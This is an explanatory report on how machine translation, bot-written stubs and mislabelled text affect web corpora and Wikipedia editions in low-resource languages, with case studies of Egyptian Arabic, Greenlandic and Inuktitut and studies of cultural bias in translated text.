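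Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied Kreutzer and colleagues' method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker checked 100 random examples from each web corpus. In HPLT 3.0, 12% were usable Lombard and 87% were in another language or weren't language at all. The languages mistaken for Lombard included Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. In CulturaX, 93% of the examples were boilerplate, nearly all from bot-written Wikipedia stubs.

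Signoroni and Rychlý had no category for machine translation, but no more than 13 of their 100 HPLT 3.0 examples were in Lombard at all, which limits how much machine-translated Lombard there can be. Mislabelled text is a much larger problem there.

### Where the text in small languages comes from

The web addresses in a corpus also give clues to who produced the text. Burchell and colleagues classified the sites behind HPLT 2.0's bitext, which pairs English with 50 other languages. Hotel and travel sites supplied 42% of the Icelandic sentences, 34% of the Malay ones and 26% of the Hebrew ones. These businesses want foreign customers, so they have a reason to translate the same page into dozens of languages. Some will have used software and others paid translators.

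In Maltese, by contrast, 68% of the bitext came from addresses ending in ".eu". Many of these belong to EU institutions, which employ human translators and publish in 24 official languages. A sentence from an EU regulation can therefore have a multi-way parallelism of 24 without being machine-translated.

Oepen and colleagues also list some of the most frequent words and phrases in HPLT 3.0. The Icelandic word for "prostitutes" appears 7 million times, in a language with fewer than half a million speakers. Phrases for "erotic massage" are among the most frequent in Swedish, Dutch and Finnish, and phrases for betting on football are common in Javanese. Oepen and colleagues treat these as signs of low-quality text and don't say how it was produced. But the same advertisements seem to recur across languages, and people are unlikely to have written them all by hand. This repetition is perhaps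 the strongest hint of mass machine translation in HPLT's results, although word counts can't prove it.

Corpus builders have begun to add machine translations on purpose. Oepen and colleagues translated English educational web text into 36 languages, including Basque, Irish, Maltese and Icelandic, producing an average of about 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language. By comparison, HPLT 3.0 contains only 3.2 billion tokens of Basque from the web. They published the translations separately, labelled as synthetic, so the text won't pass as native writing unless someone later mixes it with other text and loses the label.

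As in FineWeb2, religious text dominates HPLT 3.0's data for many of the smallest languages. Bible sites supply 98% of the documents in both Chokwe, spoken mainly in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Kamba, spoken in Kenya. For Bemba, spoken in Zambia, the share rounds to 100%. Bible sites supply more than half the documents in as many as 25 languages.

These collections are tiny. HPLT 2.0 has about 1,200 documents each in Chokwe and Kamba. A site with a page for each chapter of the Protestant Bible would have 1,189, so a single site could supply nearly all of the text. The percentages depend on which sites the researchers count. For Bemba in HPLT 2.0, Burchell and colleagues report 95% from religious and biblical sites, while Oepen and colleagues report 72% from biblical sites. Some of the text is not scripture. "Jehovah's Witnesses" is among the most frequent phrases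 in Tswana and Pedi, two languages of southern Africa, which suggests that the collections include the denomination's own publications.

In HPLT 2.0, 96% of the documents in Fon, a language of Benin, came from religious sites. Machine translation can't explain much of this, because the pages in that release end in 2023, a year before Google Translate added Fon. Human translators of scripture may work from an English or French version, but scripture was originally written in Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek. A corpus can therefore consist almost entirely of content from outside the language community, even with no machine translation and no English original.

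Human translation of religious texts may explain some of the high parallelism that Thompson and colleagues found in the languages with the least data. The word for "Jesus" is among the most frequent words in HPLT 3.0's Wolof text, which supports this explanation for Wolof. Religious sites supplied 70% of HPLT 2.0's Xhosa bitext. That share would have been lower if HPLT had not first removed pages with MT tags, but human translation of religious texts could still account for much of the parallelism in Xhosa.

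### Which languages are most affected?

The surveys differ in what they counted, in the unit and in the age of the pages, so their results can't be averaged.

| Survey | What the team counted | Unit | Languages | Date of pages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burchell and colleagues | Automatic "machine translated" label | Documents | English | 2012–2023 | 3.3% |
| Burchell and colleagues | Text that readers found unnatural | Documents | 22 | 2012–2014 and 2017–2020 | 0% (Bengali) to 28% (Asturian) |
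| Oepen and colleagues | Unnatural text, including very obvious MT | Documents | 23 | 2012–2025 | 0–1% (Catalan) to 24–30% (Czech) |
| Oepen and colleagues | Text from Bible sites | Documents | Almost 200 | 2012–2025 | Over half in up to 25 languages |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Correct text, with no test for MT | Lines | 205 corpora | 2020 or earlier | Under half correct in 87 corpora |
| Signoroni and Rychlý | Usable text in HPLT 3.0, with no test for MT | Examples | Lombard | 2012–2025 | 12% |
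| Šuppa and colleagues | Suspected machine-translated sites | Documents | Slovak | 2013–2024 | 0.28%, unconfirmed |
| Šuppa and colleagues | Machine-generated content farm | Documents | Slovak | 2013–2024 | 5.3% |

None of these results gives the share of text in a low-resource language that is machine-translated. Claims about which languages are most affected therefore rest on indirect evidence, mainly the sentence matching, the reach of translation software and the kinds of site that supply the text.

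The languages most affected are probably still those with a translation system but little native writing. Swahili, with 1.4 million documents in HPLT 2.0, is a likely example, and the betting phrases suggest that Javanese is another. The Slovak farm shows that machine-made text can quickly make up a large share of the text even in a language with plenty of native writing. The smallest languages have different problems, mainly scripture, wrong labels and bot-written stubs.

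Yoruba fits this account poorly. Google Translate supports it and HPLT 2.0 has only 66,000 Yoruba documents, yet readers of HPLT 3.0 found little unnatural text. Filtering may have removed the worst translations, but software tends to translate clumsily into languages with little training text, so Yoruba speakers should have recognised much of what remained. Support from translation software and a shortage of native text make a language vulnerable, but they don't guarantee that MT dominates its filtered corpus.

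## What happened to Wikipedia in small languages?

Wikipedia has 348 active language editions, and in some languages it is among the largest sources of text online. For many smaller languages, it is the only reference work, according to Diff. But an edition can grow even if few speakers contribute to it, because anyone can create articles in a language they can't read, and translation software makes this easy.

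Builders of training data usually trust Wikipedia more than the rest of the web. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev et al., 2024) describes two uses of Wikipedia that could spread its faults. Some teams train quality filters to prefer web pages that resemble it. Others have used it to train language identification software, including the software in CCNet, a set of tools for sorting Common Crawl by language. If a small edition is full of bad translations, both the filters and the language identifiers may learn to accept similar text from elsewhere.

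### Bot stubs, filled templates and corrected drafts

Complaints about automated Wikipedia articles often confuse bot-written articles with machine translations. The Cebuano Wikipedia, written in a Philippine language with around 20 million speakers, has 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except English. Diff attributes almost all of them to a single bot, Lsjbot. Such a bot takes a name and a few facts from a database, such as a list of animal species, and inserts them into sentence templates that its programmer wrote. The result is a very short article, called a stub. It isn't native writing in any useful sense, but it isn't machine translation either, and it need not be based on an English article.

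Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023), in *DEPTH+*, used account registrations and other records to estimate how much of each edition bots had written. Tatariya and colleagues quote these estimates as 99% for Cebuano, 90% for Waray, another Philippine language, and 68% for Swedish. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* also lists Swedish and Cebuano as editions whose article counts bots have boosted. Swedish has a great deal of other text online, much more than Cebuano, so bot-written articles make up a small part of the Swedish text a model can learn from.

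On the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, by contrast, a few people reportedly used templates and Google Translate to turn English material into articles, without anyone checking the results. These articles are machine translations, although the fixed parts of the templates make them look much like bot stubs.

Wikipedia's own Content Translation tool lets an editor correct each machine-translated draft before publishing it. The article's quality depends on whether the editor knows the language and how much care they take.

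### Egyptian Arabic and its two main accounts

At the start of 2024, the Egyptian Arabic edition had 1,621,745 articles, almost 400,000 more than the main Arabic edition. Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) found in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* that one account had created 1,436,430 of the Egyptian Arabic articles (88.6%) and another had created 113,468 (7.0%). The account in third place had created 18,334. These counts come from Wikipedia's logs, so they are among the most reliable figures on this subject.

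The same logs list every article in the edition as the work of a human, because Wikipedia separates only registered bots from other accounts, and neither of the two account holders had registered as a bot. In the main Arabic edition, a registered bot created 29% of the articles, so researchers can easily filter them out. The same filter would remove nothing from the Egyptian edition.

Both account holders were administrators of the edition until May 2020. The stewards, volunteers with authority over all the editions, then revoked their rights for abuse and for creating huge numbers of articles without authorisation. Most of the articles seem to have stayed, since the edition still had 1.63 million in November 2026.

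The number of machine-translated articles is less certain. Alshahrani and colleagues give their share as both 42.72% and 95.56% in the same paper. The higher figure is the combined share of articles created by the two accounts, so it counts all of those articles as translations. They don't explain how they calculated the lower one. They rely on earlier sources, including a 2022 book called *How I Wrote a Million Wikipedia Articles*, for the claim that the text was translated from English with Google Translate. They did not compare a sample of articles with English originals.

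Their measurements do show that the Egyptian Arabic edition is thin and repetitive. They report that 46% of its articles have fewer than 50 words, but the share calculated from their own counts is about 55%. The software they used discards articles below 50 words, and it kept 736,158 of the 1,621,745, or 45%, so they may have confused the share kept with the share lost. The same filter removed 28% of articles from the main Arabic edition and 30% from the Moroccan Arabic edition. The remaining Egyptian articles average only 100 words, compared with 300 in the main Arabic edition and 170 in the Moroccan one.

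Alshahrani and colleagues also counted repeated sequences of words. Longer sequences usually recur far less often than shorter ones, because people rarely repeat ten words exactly. In the Egyptian edition, the most common ten-word sequence occurs almost as often as the most common five-word sequence (222,935 times versus 222,964). The ten-word sequences come from explanations of astronomical terms, such as right ascension, one of the coordinates that locate an object in the sky. If no article contains the explanation more than once, roughly 30% of the articles with at least 50 words are about stars, galaxies and other astronomical objects.

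The repeated sentences contain Egyptian dialect words, such as *illi* for "which", where standard Arabic uses a different word. Someone who knew the dialect probably wrote these sentences, and software probably supplied the rest. Language identification software could reasonably label such an article as Egyptian Arabic.

The team compared vocabulary using a measure called MTLD. It is the average number of words it takes for the ratio of different words to total words to fall to 0.72, with the count restarting each time. Repetitive text reaches that threshold sooner, so it scores lower. The Egyptian edition scored 46, the main Arabic edition 71 and the Moroccan edition 90, though the Moroccan score is a bit suspect because the extracted text was full of stray formatting code. The low Egyptian score is what one would expect from templates, with or without translation.

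Alshahrani and colleagues argue that the mass-produced articles misrepresent Egyptians, who should be writing about their own knowledge and experience. The evidence for this is mixed. Articles about galaxies can hardly express a foreign opinion, since a galaxy's coordinates are the same wherever the writer lives. But one or two people chose to fill the encyclopedia with galaxies on behalf of millions of speakers. The study doesn't establish whether those people were outsiders.

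### A classifier with a perfect score

The team then built a classifier to pick out the translated articles. They first chose examples of human-written and translated articles by rule instead of by reading them. An article counted as human-written if it dated from before December 2019 and had more than five edits, more than three editors and at least as many human editors as bots. It counted as translated if one of the two accounts had created it after that date and it had fewer than five edits, fewer than three editors and at least as many bot editors as humans.

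Under these rules, 11,126 articles were classified as human-written and 155,275 as translated. The other 569,706, or 77% of the articles long enough to include, fitted neither category. The team drew 10,000 articles at random from each labelled group, trained several classifiers on 80% of them and tested the classifiers on the rest.

The best classifiers were 100% accurate, and most of them used only the number of edits. By definition, one group had more than five edits and the other had fewer than five, so a simple cutoff would have been just as accurate.

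In the same experiment, the best classifier using only the length of each article was right 91% of the time, and the best using only a numerical summary of the text was right 99.3% of the time. The two groups do read differently, but the classifier may have learned to recognise articles about stars rather than signs of translation.

The 570,000 articles that the team left out include the hard cases. For example, if an Egyptian teacher wrote a short article about her town in 2022 and nobody has edited it since, its edit history would look just like that of a translated article. The test contained no articles of this sort. Alshahrani and colleagues put their best classifier online as the Egyptian Wikipedia Scanner, which looks up an article's history and labels it. It probably recognises the most obvious translations and the most obvious original articles well, but its accuracy on the whole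 edition is unknown. Other editions would need their own rules because their histories differ.

### An audit of every edition except English

Tatariya and colleagues took a broader approach. They treated every non-English edition as if it were raw web text and measured how much of it ordinary cleaning would remove. The cleaning had three steps:

- It deleted characters from scripts that the language doesn't officially use, such as Latin letters in Cherokee.
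- It deleted articles with exactly the same text as another article.
- It deleted near-copies, meaning articles that scored above 0.85 on a scale of overlap where 1 is identical.

Together these steps removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. Almost all of the removed articles were near-copies. Cebuano lost 80% of its articles, Vietnamese 58%, Swedish 47% and Dutch 35%. Editions with more bot-written articles tended to lose more.

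Removing exact copies cut almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles, and many of the copies contained only the Yoruba word for "Reference". In Dagbani, 48 pages about different places had the same one-sentence text. Readers of HPLT 3.0 may have found so little unnatural text in Yoruba partly because nearly empty articles had been filtered out. HPLT 2.0 had a 500-character minimum, and a similar rule in HPLT 3.0 would have removed them.

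The script filter did catch some failed translations. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one, which Tatariya and colleagues attribute to translation tools that can leave whole sections untranslated. The filter can detect English in Assamese because the two languages use different scripts, but it would miss English in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet. The team also tried software that identifies English, but it deleted too much text in creoles and pidgins such as Naija, spoken in Nigeria.

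None of the three steps detects machine translation as such, so a machine-translated article passes them all if it doesn't resemble any other article in the edition. Tatariya and colleagues used the results to rank the editions in four tiers by how much text survived. Of the languages with the fewest resources, 113 reached the top tier, and the researchers take this as a sign of dedicated communities. They are probably right in many cases, but an edition made up of a thousand different articles, all badly machine-translated, could also reach the top tier.

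The audit is better evidence about empty and duplicated articles, showing that a large edition can be mostly filler and a tiny one can be in good order. It also shows that simple cleaning does little harm, since test models trained on the cleaned text mostly did as well as or better than those trained on everything.

### Greenlandic, Inuktitut and four African languages

The best evidence about unique but badly translated articles comes from people who can read them. On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, the volunteers who decide which editions Wikipedia should have, agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. It gave its reasons in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, at first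 from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, had often been nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it alone.

The committee concluded that the edition could harm the language. It also mentioned that attitudes in Greenland toward the project seemed negative. Any content worth keeping was to go to the Incubator, a site where volunteers prepare new editions.

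The committee didn't state what share of the articles was machine-translated or from which language. English and Danish are both obvious candidates. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that both languages dominate academic life for Greenlanders who study in Denmark, and that public authorities often issue legal documents in Danish. So although the Greenlandic edition is strong evidence that machine translation can ruin a small Wikipedia, it only weakly suggests that the text began as English.

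Jacob Judah covered the case in his MIT Technology Review investigation *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) and looked for the same problem elsewhere. Volunteers on the editions in four African languages told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences included machine-translated passages.

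Both figures are estimates, unlike the tally of who created the Egyptian articles. The volunteers based theirs on impressions rather than a random sample, and people who often correct bad translations may overestimate how common such translations are. But they edit these articles regularly, unlike many of the people who labelled text in the large surveys of web corpora. If even the lower end of the volunteers' range is right, machine translation makes up a much larger share of these editions than any web survey has found by reading documents.

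The Inuktitut estimate also needs care because it excludes the shortest pages and counts pages that are only partly machine-translated. The edition had 426 articles in November 2026, so the estimate covers a few hundred pages at most, far fewer than the 1.5 million articles from the two Egyptian accounts. But a few hundred pages of connected prose would be valuable to a developer who wants Inuktitut text, and bad translations would be a serious problem if most of the pages contained them.

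### When translation tools help

Translation software has also helped some small editions. According to a post on Diff from May 2025, the number of articles made with Content Translation in Indic languages grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years. Editors deleted these articles less often than articles written from scratch. Basque editors credit translation tools with growth in their edition, which has about half a million articles.

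In one quarterly analysis by Wikimedia covering all Wikipedia editions, editors had deleted 2.88% of the articles made with the Content Translation tool and 13.21% of the others. The lower rate for translations is encouraging, but the comparison favours the tool because each translated article is about a subject that another edition has already accepted. Articles written from scratch include jokes, advertisements and newcomers' experiments that would be deleted in any language. The larger editions also presumably have the most influence on the totals.

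In some smaller editions the pattern is reversed. Wikimedia found four where editors deleted the translated articles more often, by at least two percentage points. Kurdish had been on this list for four quarters in a row. The 2021 figures in *Deletion statistics comparison* include some extreme cases:

| Edition | Deleted, made with Content Translation | Deleted, other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian | 39% | 1.2% |
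| Moroccan Arabic | 36% | 1.64% |
| Javanese | 96.2% | 12% |
| All editions, January–March 2021 | 2.8% | 15.2% |

A high deletion rate suggests that the translations were poor, but also that somebody noticed. A rate near zero could mean that the translations were excellent or that nobody was checking them, so it is good news only if the edition has editors who read new articles and can judge them. Fluent readers' opinions of a random sample of the surviving articles would be much more useful than the deletion rate.

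Another way to judge the process is to measure how much people change the software's draft. The Open Knowledge Association is a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of AI, and some Wikipedia editors have disputed the quality of the results. Its founder reports that in a 2025 evaluation, translators changed 27% of the AI text before publication, which suggests that they do edit the drafts. But the founder has an obvious interest in the result, and the figure is hard to interpret. The 73% that stayed the same may have been correct already, or the translators may have missed mistakes in it. Changing 27% of the text may be enough to fix a good draft, but a Greenlandic draft that is mostly nonsense would still contain nonsense after that much editing.

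Software quality therefore matters as well as the editor's diligence. In languages that had no machine translation before MinT, volunteers can now produce a draft in seconds, and so can people who don't speak the language. Diff attributes the success in Indic languages to open models, which communities can adapt, and to an editor making the final decision. The editor's role seems far more important. The two Egyptian account holders had a reasonably good translation system for Arabic, but the result was still poor because nobody reviewed it.

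### How many people are there to correct mistakes?

Diff argues that a Wikipedia edition is small when it lacks people who can notice a bad edit and undo it. Article count is a poor measure of size, it argues, because an edition with few articles can be healthy while one with millions can have almost nobody looking after it. In May 2026 the Gujarati edition had three administrators and 84 editors active in the past month, for a language with tens of millions of speakers. Kannada had five administrators and Hindi about seven.

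Dividing the number of articles by the number of active users gives a rough idea of the workload. These figures are from November 2026.

| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,270,818 | 253,592 | 29 |
| Gujarati | 30,944 | 96 | 322 |
| Basque | 502,508 | 1,035 | 486 |
| Yoruba | 41,392 | 64 | 647 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,634,250 | 315 | 5,188 |
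| Cebuano | 6,116,394 | 209 | 29,265 |
| Inuktitut | 426 | 27 | 16 |

The ratio of articles to active users clearly separates the mass-produced editions from the rest. Cebuano's 209 active users could not check its six million articles, even if they did nothing else for years. Basque has more articles per active user than Gujarati, but its thousand active users can organise in ways that Gujarati's 96 can't, such as agreeing on rules, dividing up the subjects and keeping somebody watching the list of new articles.

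The Inuktitut edition is the exception. It has fewer articles per active user than the English edition, yet most of its longer pages reportedly contain machine translation. The count of active users includes everyone who has edited recently, whether or not they know the language. Some may be volunteers who visit dozens of editions to fix links or remove vandalism. Similarly, hardly any of the Greenlandic edition's contributors over the years were Greenlanders. The number of fluent active editors matters more, but Wikipedia doesn't record it.

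Automated quality measures can miss this too. The DEPTH+ score multiplies an edition's number of editors by its edits per page and by its ratio of articles to other pages, so collaborative editions score higher and editions full of bot stubs score lower. Tatariya and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.31) between that score and the share of text that survived their cleaning. Neither measure accounts for whether the editors speak the language.

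### The rules now in force

Each edition mostly makes its own rules, and English Wikipedia has the strictest ones described here. Under its long-standing translation guidance, an unedited machine translation is worse than no article. During 2025 and 2026, according to Diff, it also introduced speedy deletion for AI-generated text, which lets administrators remove an article without the usual discussion. It restricted articles written by language models and set up a project to clean up existing ones. English Wikipedia needs these rules least, since it has a quarter of a million active users to enforce them. The rules don't apply to the Yoruba or Gujarati editions, and according to Diff, an edition with 84 active editors can't organize a similar clean-up.

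Wikipedia's rules on bots give small editions some protection. A bot that creates articles needs approval, and its account carries a label that lets researchers filter out its work. But the label depends on the operator's honesty. The Egyptian articles came from ordinary accounts run by the same administrators who should have enforced the rules.

When an edition's editors can't protect it, outsiders can step in, but they usually do so late. The stewards removed the two Egyptian administrators' rights but left most of the articles in place. The Language Committee can close an edition, as it did with Greenlandic on 27 September 2025, after 20 years. The Cree edition closed the same day. The committee requires a new edition to have enough fluent users. This is the right test, but many existing editions might fail it today.

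Closing an edition stops new machine translations from appearing there, but the old ones remain in copies that people have already downloaded. Developers who train models on Wikipedia often use these copies.

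## Whose views does the translated text express?

Even a flawless translation could be a poor substitute for native writing if it mainly expressed outsiders' ideas. An author's perspective can show in the choice of subject, the facts and examples, the judgements the author takes for granted, and the words and categories of the original language. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a text on a foreign subject may not express foreign opinions.

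### An advice page and a bus timetable

Suppose the Ohio page on being taken seriously at work contains this paragraph:

> Do your colleagues not take you seriously? Speak early in every meeting, even if your boss is older than you. When Jessica joined a bank in Columbus, she asked for a yearly performance review and brought a list of her achievements. Assertive people get promoted over quiet ones.

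A translation service might render it in Swahili like this:

> Je, wenzako hawakuchukulii kwa uzito? Zungumza mapema katika kila mkutano, hata kama bosi wako ana umri mkubwa kuliko wewe. Jessica alipojiunga na benki moja huko Columbus, aliomba tathmini ya utendaji ya kila mwaka na kuleta orodha ya mafanikio yake. Watu wenye uthubutu hupandishwa cheo. Watu wakimya hupuuzwa.

Someone in Ohio decided that readers need help with office promotions. Many Swahili speakers farm or run small businesses and might have picked a different subject, but many others work in offices in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam and could find the page useful.

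An editor could easily change details such as Jessica, Columbus and the bank to local ones such as Amina and Mombasa, but translation software normally leaves names alone. The yearly performance review is harder to replace, because advice to ask for one is of little use to a reader whose employer has never held them.

The judgements are less visible. The paragraph assumes that an employee should advertise her own achievements and that speaking up before an older boss is admirable. The translation contains only this view. A Swahili-speaking author might share it, or might think that a junior employee who does this lacks *heshima*, or respect, and advise her to let a senior colleague praise her instead.

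Finally, some of the words and categories come from English. "Assertive" has no exact everyday equivalent in Swahili, and *uthubutu* is closer to "daring". The translation therefore praises a slightly different quality but keeps the English division of people into assertive and quiet.

*More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who once helped translate an American television notice into Spanish. The notice asked viewers to imagine water pollution as rubber duckies. A colleague from Mexico City found the literal Spanish bizarre because the toy is an icon of US culture, and as Livingstone remembers it, they settled on "toys". When Livingstone recently gave ChatGPT the same line, it produced the literal version in grammatical Spanish.

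A translated timetable for buses from Nairobi to Mombasa expresses almost no foreign views. The towns are Kenyan, the buses leave at the same time in any language, and the text makes no judgements. The one risk is a factual error, because Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from about six in the morning. Eight in the morning is *saa mbili*, "hour two", so a word-for-word translation, *saa nane* ("hour eight"), would bring passengers to the station at two in the afternoon.

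The most widely translated sentences in Thompson and colleagues' data tend towards conversation and opinion, so they probably resemble the advice page more than the timetable.

### Subjects, names and places

According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), translated corpora inherit the content of their source documents and so lack the target community's own knowledge, names and conventions. The paper mentions this as a limitation but doesn't test it. Several other studies have measured parts of it.

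People who write in different languages tend to write about different things. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, compared text first written in English with text translated into English from six other languages. Using translations put all the words in one language, so the team could sort them into topics and calculate a score:

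score = B / [½(W₁ + W₂)]

B is the average topic similarity between a text from one group and a text from the other. W₁ and W₂ are the average similarities within each group. The score is 1 if the groups cover the same topics in the same proportions and 0 if they share no topics. In a trial with known material, European Parliament debates scored 0.29 against film subtitles and 0.99 against other debates.

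For social media posts, the score for overlap with English was 0.81 for German, 0.71 for Finnish, Russian and Chinese, 0.64 for Nepali and 0.61 for Japanese. Japanese scored lowest even though it has far more text than Nepali, so the gap has more to do with distance between communities than with how much text a language has. Scores for news were more uniform, at 0.76 to 0.79 for German, Finnish and Russian, because the articles were mostly about international events.

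Translationese could have lowered the scores, so Shen and colleagues checked for it. They trained a classifier to distinguish English sentences from the same sentences after translation into German and back. Given only the topics, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, but 64% of the time when the translations came from sentences first written in German. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what people chose to write about.

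The study covers translation into English, while most of the mass translation discussed so far is out of English. But if Nepali speakers and English speakers post about different things, English posts translated into Nepali will also differ from what Nepali speakers usually post.

*Explaining Translationese* (2022) reports that a classifier trained to separate translations from originals relied partly on the names of places and countries. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) gives an example from European Parliament data, in which German text translated from Spanish mentions places in Spain and text originally written in German tends to mention places in Germany.

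In *CIDAR*, Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Arabic. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 9,109 English examples of instructions and answers, the kind developers use to train chatbots. The most common places in the translations were the United States and New York, and John was among the most common names. Most Arab countries came up only about ten times each. Sudan came up more often because many recipes included peanuts, which are called "Sudanese beans" in Arabic.

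About a dozen reviewers then edited the examples and changed 64% of them, a figure that includes corrections of ordinary language errors. After the edits, the most common places were Yemen and Egypt, and the most common name was Muhammad. The count from before the edits is good evidence of what translation leaves in place. The later count is much weaker evidence of what Arabic speakers would have written, because the reviewers had instructions to replace names like John Smith with Arab ones.

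Existing Arabic corpora differ in the same respect. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, took 250 sentences about Arab settings from social media and removed a name, food, place or similar item from each. For each of six corpora, they used counts of short word sequences to calculate whether an Arab or a Western item was more likely to fill the gap. Western items scored highest in Arabic Wikipedia, followed by international news and Common Crawl text, and lowest in local news and tweets.

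Naous and colleagues suggest that machine translation could explain the Common Crawl result, but they didn't separate translated pages from original ones. They attribute the Wikipedia result mostly to the site's many articles on Western subjects. Arabic speakers can write such articles without translating anything.

A comparison of question collections comes closer to isolating the effect of translation. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) linked the people, places and organisations in several datasets to countries. One collection, MLQA, has the same geography in all seven of its languages because its questions were translated from English. For another, TyDi-QA, people wrote questions separately in each of 11 languages. Its Swahili questions refer to Swahili-speaking countries more often than its English questions do, although they still lean towards the West.

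### Words and moral judgements

Few studies have directly compared native and translated writing in small languages. In *NusaWrites*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) had native speakers of local languages of Indonesia write paragraphs of at least 100 words on set topics and translate tweets and hotel reviews from Indonesian. English loan words made up about 0.1% of the words in the original paragraphs, 1% in the translations, and roughly 5% to 15% in the Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese editions of Wikipedia. Words from everyday local life, such as *angkot*, a shared minibus, were more common in both the paragraphs and the translations than in Wikipedia.

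The difference between 0.1% and 1% is hard to interpret. The writers were told to use only the local language except for names, which would have kept English words out whatever their outlook. The translators also worked from Indonesian, a language they shared with the original authors, so the experiment tests a mild form of translation. Wikipedia's higher figures partly reflect its subjects, because an article on chemistry needs more international terms than a paragraph about food.

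Moral judgements seem to survive translation well. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. Trained readers had labelled the English posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski then compared how accurately classifiers trained on the English posts and on the Polish translations predicted these labels.

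The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with a given label above a random post without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the Reddit posts, the classifier scored 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish for the "care" label. When Skórski pooled all the posts from each site, the largest gap between the two languages was 0.019, for "authority" on Twitter.

A moral judgement in an English post is usually still recognisable in the Polish translation. This helps researchers who need Polish data on moral language. But if such translations entered a corpus as ordinary Polish text, the corpus would contain American arguments about policing and elections with their moral content largely intact.

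The study doesn't show that Polish readers would see the same morals in the posts, because no Polish speakers labelled the translations. Skórski suspects that the wider gap for authority reflects differences in how Poles express it. New labels could test this. Polish also has plenty of text online, and a 2026 language model translates far better than the software that produced much of the older Swahili text on the web. Worse software might lose more of the original judgement, or garble it into something that neither community believes.

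None of these studies compares the moral judgements in translated and native-authored text in the same low-resource language, so there is much better evidence that translated text contains foreign names and subjects than that it expresses foreign values.

### How 20 Wikipedia editions describe the same concepts

Wikipedia's language editions cover many of the same subjects, so comparing them is another way to look for differences in outlook. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, measured how differently 20 editions describe 150 concepts, with 30 each from religion, politics, science and technology, and popular culture. The other 30, which included chemical elements, colours and common animals, were for calibration, because editors have little cultural reason to describe them differently.

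The design allowed for 3,000 articles, and Chen found 2,799 that were long enough to use. The Swahili edition had usable articles on only 106 of the 150 concepts (71%), while every other edition had them on at least 89%.

Chen analysed only the opening section of each article. LaBSE, a program much like LASER, produced an embedding for every sentence, and Chen averaged the embeddings for each article. The raw distance between two articles is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their averaged embeddings.

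Raw distances are misleading because LaBSE aligns some languages better than others. On average, the calibration articles were 0.107 apart in Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 apart in Hindi and Chinese. Hindi and Chinese editors are unlikely to disagree that much about colours and chemical elements. Chen therefore subtracted this average for each pair of languages:

calibrated distance = raw distance − average raw distance of the calibration articles in the same two languages

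Suppose the Hindi and Chinese articles on pilgrimage are 0.45 apart and the Persian and Indonesian ones are 0.17 apart. After calibration, the distances are 0.061 and 0.063, so the two pairs differ by about the same amount. A negative calibrated distance means two articles are closer together than calibration articles in those languages usually are.

Chen repeated the analysis with two similar programs, MPNet and CMLM, to see how much the results depended on LaBSE. The table gives the average calibrated distance for each domain.

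| Domain | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026 | −0.042 |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041 |
| Science and technology | −0.024 | −0.032 | −0.063 |

Religion ranked first and science last with all three programs. But the positive result for religion was statistically significant only with LaBSE, so the ranking is more secure than the claim that religious articles differ more than neutral ones. Politics averaged close to zero with LaBSE because its concepts varied widely: censorship scored +0.108 and democracy −0.068. Sacrifice had the highest score of all, +0.115.

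Chen then checked whether automated articles had affected the results, since bots and translation could make the editions more alike. The audit covered 889 articles, including every usable one in Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian and a sample from each of the other editions. Chen flagged an article if its creator made it with Wikipedia's Content Translation tool or had a username ending in "bot", or if more than half of its recent editors had such usernames.

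The flags caught 13.3% of the audited articles overall and 44 of the 106 in Swahili (41.5%). Hindi came next with 15%, and most European editions had 7% or less. Removing the flagged articles lowered the average for religion only slightly, from +0.034 to +0.032.

Removing machine-translated articles slightly reduced the average distance between editions on religion. The small size of the change counts against the idea that these articles created the differences between editions. The result also counts against the idea that they were hiding much larger differences, because removing them should then have increased the distance.

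However, the average could hardly have revealed a problem in Swahili. Twenty languages form 190 pairs, and only 19 include Swahili. A Swahili article translated from English would be unusually close only to the English article, and about as far from the Korean one as the English article is. Even if the whole Swahili edition were translated from the English one, the strongest effect would be on one of the 190 pairs.

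The flags are also imprecise. They group bot-written stubs with translations that a fluent editor may have corrected carefully, and could include articles that people wrote and bots later tidied. They miss translations made without the tool, such as text pasted in from Google Translate.

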